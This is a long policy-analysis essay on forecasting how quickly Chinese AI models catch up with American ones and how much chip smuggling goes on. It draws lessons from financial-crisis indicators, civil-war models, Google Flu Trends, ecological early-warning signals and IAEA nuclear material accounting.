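In a growing market, a forecast of growth is hard to get wrong, so it deserves less credit than a forecast of how much growth there will be. In late 2023, for example, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged that chip smuggling to China was still fairly small but expected larger operations to follow, without giving a number. Epoch AI considers this prediction borne out, and later indictments and press investigations support that view. CNAS was right about the direction but much too low on quantity, since its own later estimate for 2024 was 11 times its earlier one.

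A better test is under way. CAISI found in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so a Chinese model should match it around late December. This prediction assumes that Chinese models improve as quickly as American ones did over the same stretch of CAISI's scale.

In April, a sensible forecast would have given a 75 or 80 per cent chance of a match within eight months. Of the 15 past matches on the ECI, 13 took eight months or less, which suggests a probability of about 87 per cent. A lower figure is more sensible because several of those matches came from the same Chinese model, and because China's lag since 2023 has ranged from 4 to 14 months by Epoch AI's daily measure. That range would allow a match anywhere from August 2026 to June 2027.

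On 17 July, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier. By that measure, the forecast of a December match came true five months early. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was still two points below GPT-5.5 Pro in mid-August, when the September data ended. This gap was not evidence against a December match, because none of the 15 past matches had come so soon after a release.

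The forecast is still unresolved in December 2026 on CAISI's scale, which is the fairest one to use because the eight-month figure came from it. The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only hacking. Moonshot has since introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its position on a different ranking can't resolve the forecast unless GPT-5.5 has been given the same tests. Anyone making the next such forecast should name the index, the version and the margin before the forecast period begins.

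### Why agreement is not a test

Analysts can check a forecast against what happens, but nobody knows the true number of smuggled chips to check an estimate against. Epoch AI's two estimates, one based on cases of diversion and one on dealers' sales, could therefore both be wrong even if they agree.

The agreement between the two estimates is unimpressive because the methods are imprecise and share some evidence. Each range spans about a factor of ten, so the two would have overlapped even if one median had been twice the other. Some cases appear in both, so a smuggler who exaggerated to one reporter could have pushed up both totals.

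An outside count of the chips in even one large case would be a better check. If the law firm counting Megaspeed's chips found nearly all of them, Epoch AI would have to lower its estimate of diversion, and the dealer estimate would look too high as well.

### When the other side knows the indicators

Unlike storms, companies and governments can read export rules and think-tank reports and react to them. The limits in the American chip rules of October 2022 included one on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. IFP notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. An analyst who counted only restricted chips would have missed the H800s sold during that time.

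Advance notice of a rule can have the same effect. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the December 2024 rule, and according to IFP, Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Huawei also obtained over two million advanced chip dies, the bare processors before packaging, through shell companies. A watch list of company names is of little use when a buyer can register new companies this way.

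Some indicators can be faked as well as avoided. A developer can try to look level with the frontier by tuning its model for the public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but by eight on CAISI's. Inspectors can be misled too. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted.

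Private tests are one remedy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of its ranking to tests with hidden questions or answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. Tuning for public tests probably explains part of the change, but the company also replaced several kinds of task. Hidden questions don't always favour American models, since Kimi K3 had come second on one of the company's private tests in July.

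The countries and companies being watched can also withdraw data. In May 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to company registrations, patents and procurement documents, partly because American think tanks, including Georgetown's CSET, had been using such records to study its technology and armed forces. CSET still collected thousands of military notices from 2023 and 2024, but outsiders don't know which ones are missing. DW reported that after Kimi K3's release, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models and his Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Such threats give a Chinese company with a very strong model another reason not to disclose it.

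An agency could keep its thresholds secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether it had changed them after the fact. To allow that check, it could deposit each threshold and forecast with an auditor, sealed and dated, and open them a year later. It could also rely more on indicators that are expensive to fake or avoid. A company can rename itself for a few hundred dollars, but to hide the heat from 50,000 chips it would have to spread them over many buildings.

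A warning is harder to test if it prompts a response that works. On 27 November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that new limits on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation might widen China's lag to as much as nine months. If no Chinese model matches GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale by the end of December, the eight-month forecast may have been wrong when it was made in April, or the American response in November may have made it wrong. Forecasters can allow for this by giving two probabilities in advance, perhaps 80 per cent if the rules stay as they are and 65 per cent if the government tightens them. Only the probability that matches what the government did is then scored, so the forecaster can't choose between them afterwards.

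Officials can test individual indicators more reliably by choosing at random which chip orders to inspect or delay, since there are far more chip orders than national catch-ups. If they inspected a random sample of 100 orders that had raised no alarm and found every chip where it was supposed to be, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 3 per cent of such orders involved diversion. They could also delay a random half of the moderately suspicious orders and compare what happened to the chips in each half. This would be hard to defend for the largest orders, because officials would knowingly be letting some suspicious ones through.

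## What carries over from finance, conflict, disease and nuclear monitoring?

Economists, political scientists, epidemiologists, ecologists and nuclear inspectors have built warning systems for decades, and most have had far more past cases to learn from than AI analysts have. AI analysts can easily copy their methods, but the methods depend on conditions that AI may not meet, such as a long record of similar events or a measurement that keeps the same meaning from year to year.

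### Finance: who gets hit, and when

The 2008 financial crisis tested the indicators that economists had developed after earlier crises. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why the crisis hit some of 107 countries harder than others. This was easier than forecasting because they already knew that a crisis had happened and when. They measured the damage by the 2008 changes in each country's output, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating. They then tested more than 60 possible causes, using data from 2006 or earlier, including house prices, bank regulation, government debt and corruption.

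Only one of these, the size of the stock market's rise before the crisis, consistently predicted the damage. House prices did not, although almost every account of the crisis mentions them. Countries with large trade deficits or small foreign reserves also did worse in some versions of the analysis, but few results held when the method changed slightly. The stock market result could also be due to chance, because about three out of 60 variables unrelated to the damage would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test.

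Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, were more hopeful. They chose their indicators from 83 earlier studies rather than picking ones to fit the 2008 crisis. Foreign reserves had been a significant predictor in 50 of those studies and the real exchange rate in 48. Reserves also helped predict the damage in 2008, since countries that held more of them in 2007 generally suffered less. Frankel and Saravelos think their results were clearer than Rose and Spiegel's mainly because they measured the damage over the worst months, September 2008 to March 2009, while Rose and Spiegel used calendar years. Rose and Spiegel later updated their work in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* and still found few clear, reliable indicators.

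Reserves have been a successful indicator because a central bank with plenty of dollars can buy its own currency when investors are selling it. Compute is a similar resource in AI, because a country needs enough of it to train a frontier model, however good its researchers are. But reserves indicate which countries are vulnerable, not when a crisis will come, and Rose and Spiegel consider timing harder to predict. In AI, the question of which country to watch is mostly settled, because China is the only one close behind the United States. An AI warning system would therefore have to predict timing.

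Rose and Spiegel offer three possible reasons for their failure. Each country's crisis may have had a different cause, a single global shock may have hit countries in ways unrelated to their own policies, or the crisis may have spread from one country to the others. The last possibility has a close parallel in AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the capability becomes available in every country at once, regardless of how many chips and researchers each country has. An analyst who compared national statistics would find no pattern in which countries gained access, because all of them did. National indicators are more useful for predicting which country will produce a capability than which will obtain one.

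### Conflict: many cases, and a model that aged

Forecasters of civil war have much more data. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), working for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, identified 141 outbreaks of civil war, democratic collapse and similar upheavals between 1955 and 2003. For each of the 117 outbreaks with usable data, they compared the affected country with three stable countries from the same region, using data from two years before the outbreak. Doctors study rare diseases in a similar way, by comparing patients with healthy people.

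The resulting model has only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The most dangerous regime type was a partial democracy split into uncompromising factions, with odds of an outbreak over 30 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal. The model correctly classified about 80 per cent of the outbreaks and 82 per cent of the stable cases.

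This accuracy would be less impressive in practice, because outbreaks made up a quarter of the sample but followed in only 1.9 per cent of real country-years (one country observed for one year). In 1,000 typical country-years, the model would catch about 15 of the 19 outbreaks and raise about 180 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be right. The model does better if officials act only on its highest scores. In the sample, 87 per cent of the cases in the top tenth of risk had an outbreak two years later. Adjusting for the true base rate reduces this to roughly 28 per cent, which is still about 15 times the average risk.

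Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on 1995 to 2004, using only data from before each forecast year. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's predictive power had peaked in that same decade and had been relatively poor since. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other conflict models and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

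Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run a newer system called VIEWS, which forecasts deaths from armed conflict month by month. They have also organised a public forecasting contest. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams had to forecast the number of deaths in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. Each forecast had to assign probabilities to a range of possible numbers, so a team that was confidently wrong would score worse than one that admitted its uncertainty.

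*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) also describes simple forecasts that the contest's organisers published for comparison. One predicts no deaths anywhere. Another predicts that each country's coming months will resemble its past 12, and a third draws numbers at random from the past 20 years of all countries. These are harder to beat than they look, because most countries have no battle deaths in most months and wars tend to continue. Someone forecasting the spread of AI capabilities could do the same now, by publishing a forecast that China's next lag will resemble its past ones and checking whether more elaborate systems do better.

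Copying the forecasting models themselves would be much harder. Goldstone and colleagues had data on 117 outbreaks, but there is not yet a single case of a Chinese model matching an American record in less than half the average time. Analysts could get more events by tracking each skill separately in many countries, since ten skills in 20 countries would give 200 combinations. But a single open-weight release could produce dozens of matches on one day, and these would be no more informative than one event. And if the causes of civil war can change within a decade, the signs of an AI catch-up could change much faster, as developers switch from bought chips to rented ones.

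### Disease: when the meaning of a measurement changes

In 2008 Google began estimating how many Americans had flu from what they typed into its search engine. Google Flu Trends could deliver an estimate one or two weeks before the official figures, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles from doctors' reports. Google's engineers tested 50 million common search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 past CDC data points. With so many terms, some, such as those about high-school basketball, matched the flu season only because they were also popular in winter.

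*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that Google's flu estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, it was about double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had an average error about a third smaller than Google's.

Accidental matches were one problem, and Google's repeated changes to its search engine were another. For example, Google started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Such changes probably led more people to search for flu even though no more of them were ill. The search counts were still accurate, but their relationship to illness had changed.

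Several AI indicators have the same weakness. Anthropic improved its detection software between its two counts of distillation traffic, so part of the twelvefold increase may be due to better detection. A developer's score on public tests also means less once the developer tunes its models for them. Companies that distil models try to make their queries look ordinary, whereas people with flu had no reason to disguise their searches.

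Lazer and colleagues found that search data was still useful alongside the older CDC figures. Combining the two and regularly adjusting for recent errors produced an average error less than half that of Google's estimates alone. Tests by CAISI and UK AISI could play the same role for AI as the CDC's figures did for flu, because they are slow but measure the capability itself. After each test, analysts could check how much distillation traffic or chip buying had preceded the model and adjust their estimates. But the CDC publishes new flu figures every week, while only eight Chinese models matched American records between September 2024 and July 2026. Analysts could therefore rely on a misleading AI indicator for many months before a test exposed the error.

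### Ecology: warnings from slow recovery

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that would work even without a record of similar events. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then suddenly turn murky. Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009) that shortly before such a tipping point, many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, such as a storm that stirs up a lake. This is called critical slowing down.

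It can be measured without knowing much about the lake. Let x be the distance of some quantity, such as the amount of algae, from its usual level. In the simplest model:

x tomorrow = a × x today + a random disturbance

Here a is the share of today's deviation that remains tomorrow. As the lake recovers more slowly, a gets closer to 1. Each day then resembles the day before more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The fluctuations also get larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded:

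Variance of x = variance of the disturbances ÷ (1 − a²)

If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even though the disturbances themselves have not changed.

Carpenter and colleagues tested this on a real lake in an experiment published in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass, which changed what the smaller fish ate and where they swam, and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

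Most other evidence came from past collapses, and Boettiger and Hastings objected to this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). They simulated a population that was not approaching a tipping point but could still crash by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were common in the runs that crashed, because a population has to drift far from its usual level before it crashes. Similar drifts happen in populations that recover, but a researcher who studies only crashes will miss those cases. The fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing a warning sign before a collapse with the chance of a collapse after seeing the sign.

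Critical slowing down itself is of little use for AI. It requires a system that normally returns to a stable level, which neither the American nor the Chinese frontier has. It also requires a long series of measurements. China's lag can be calculated for every day, but between releases it grows by one day each day. Its autocorrelation is therefore always close to 1, and the ecologists' test would give a constant false warning.

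Boettiger and Hastings's objection to testing warning signals only on systems that crashed applies to AI much better than the early-warning method itself does. A back-test on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 alone has the same flaw, because it covers only developers that caught up. Developers that failed to catch up could serve as the comparison group.

### Nuclear material: a known amount and a known time

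Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of knowing what they are looking for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly enough material to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. It also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb parts, and uses that estimate to set its deadline for detecting a theft or diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Deadline for detection |
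|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The inspectors' basic tool is a material balance, much like a shop's stocktaking:

Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

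The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan announced that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai pilot plant after about 25 years of operation. It later recalculated the figure as 59 kg, and nobody has shown that any of the plutonium was stolen.

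Inspectors have used nuclear material accounting to catch at least one country cheating. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had regularly visited the declared facilities and found no discrepancies in the accounts. They learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a large secret programme, partly in other buildings at the site they had been inspecting. The IAEA responded with a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to places that a country has not declared.

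The same calculation works more precisely for chips, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's inspectors listed equipment at Megaspeed equivalent to about 86,000 processors, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The shortfall is 37 per cent of imports, far beyond any measurement error at a plutonium plant, though the inspectors may not have seen every site.

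### Could officials treat chips like uranium?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, though trusted buyers could get an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips on site against the declared stock, aided by tamper-evident cameras. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed old chips, to prevent secret resale.

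Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry of chips with unique numbers, random audits and an agreement under which only countries that accept inspections may import the best chips. The supply of chips suits this plan better than the supply of nuclear equipment does. Belfield points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while each type of nuclear equipment on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

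It would be much harder to work out what a chip is for than what enriched uranium is for. Power stations normally use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent, so a country that enriches well beyond the needs of its reactors reveals something about its plans. An H100 is the same chip whether its owner uses it to design medicines or to train a hacking model. Even a complete count of the chips in a data centre would not show who was renting them.

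A significant quantity of chips would also shrink over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is today. Suppose it is 32,000 H100s now and falls sixfold a year, as the compute needed for a given model may. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors, if each counts as one H100, would amount to about one and a half significant quantities now and more than 50 in two years. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and watch ever smaller buyers, whose chips have ordinary uses.

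Inspectors would also have less time to act. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment machines so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors who visited regularly could then expect to notice an attempt long before it succeeded. A developer that already has a suitable cluster could train and release a model in under three months, so inspectors would need to visit at least monthly. They could not act in time against a finished open-weight model, because a buyer could install one within days, and 40 H100s are enough to run even Kimi K3.

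An even more basic problem is that AI models can be copied. A material balance works because plutonium that leaves one place must be somewhere else. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's books still balance. Accounting therefore cannot track the model itself, and can at best cover the chips that people use to train or run it.

Some of the supporting evidence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is also too optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. If that held generally, compute would explain about nine-tenths of the differences in performance between models. Mertens and colleagues found that it explained only 32 per cent across 809 models, though much more at the frontier. *Superintelligence Strategy* also states that satellites can easily detect undeclared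 data centres, which is true of the largest sites but not of smaller ones.

### What the proposal can still do

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply to several of these objections. First, unlike uranium, a chip can report where it is, by exchanging signals with computers at known locations and measuring the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away, which is precise enough to distinguish Johor from Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. Manufacturers could add the feature to many existing chips with a software update, and could make chips stop working if they were moved without permission.

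They also do not expect chip controls to stop China. They propose deterring rival powers with the threat of sabotage, and using the controls against terrorists and small hostile states, which have fewer ways to get around them. Separately, they would guard the weights of dangerous models, and they want an international ban on publishing any model with an expert virologist's skills. They accept that chip controls would be imperfect and temporary, but argue that the controls would give governments time to prepare other defences. As a precedent, they cite the help America gave Russia, in both countries' interests, to secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

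This answers the objection about falling compute requirements fairly well, at least for a few years. Even if those requirements fell sixfold in a year, a small group would still need about 5,400 H100s, which it would struggle to obtain unnoticed if every chip reported its location. It is less convincing about copying, because the whole plan then depends on the separate ban. If one Chinese company published a sufficiently dangerous model, a group with 40 chips could run it even if millions of other chips were tracked. The ban would need China's agreement, but several leading Chinese developers have built their business on publishing weights.

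The comparison with uranium is most useful for early warning about frontier models. Belfield's case depends on the largest training runs continuing to grow. He expects that a run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, and he concedes that his case weakens if algorithms improve a lot or developers learn to spread training over many sites. If training runs do keep growing, a registry could reveal that a country was preparing to train a model better than any before it. It would be much less useful for warning that a country was about to match last year's model, which is what most rapid diffusion would involve.

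Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a measure that an analyst could adopt without a treaty: the number of advanced chips whose location is unknown. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling to China comes close to this measure, but it is only as reliable as its assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected.

### A detection rate from other crimes

Epoch AI uses a detection rate of about a quarter for diverted chips, drawing on estimates that 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud come to light. Using the fraud figure instead of the tax figure would reduce the rough total for diversion from 610,000 H100e to about 460,000.

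Researchers in both fields can find out how much they normally miss. Tax authorities audit some returns at random, including ones that look honest. The figure for corporate fraud matches a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The three researchers compared how much fraud surfaced at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of fraud normally comes to light. Nobody has done a similar check on chip buyers.

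The rate for chips may be lower than for fraud, because investors who lose money to a fraud can sue, whereas both sides of a smuggled sale are usually satisfied with it. But Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers there can advertise and talk to reporters, which few fraudsters would do. Epoch AI also considers fraud a closer comparison than drug smuggling.

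Smuggling also takes time to come to light. Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, four months after the period it covers, and acknowledges that some investigations may not yet be public. The US government had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to its main suspicious customer long before the indictment made the case public. If a third of all smuggling will eventually come to light, but only half of that third had done so by April, the detection rate would be about 17 per cent and the total about 900,000 H100e.

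The size of each case could push the estimate the other way. Epoch AI applies the same detection rate to all cases, although two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the known chips. Large schemes are probably easier to discover because they involve more people, paperwork and money. If investigators had found 80 per cent of the chips in large schemes but only 10 per cent of those in small ones, the total would be about 400,000. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million covers both results, so it is more trustworthy than the figure in the middle.

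Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about a fifth of all the fish. The nearly 400 servers that reporters traced through Chinese bank filings could serve as a second catch. Manufacturers could use the serial numbers to check how many of these servers came from the smuggling cases that Epoch AI had already counted. If a quarter did, the assumption of 25 per cent would look reasonable. This check would use evidence about chips rather than taxes, but it would be imperfect because companies that list their servers in official filings may be less secretive than most.
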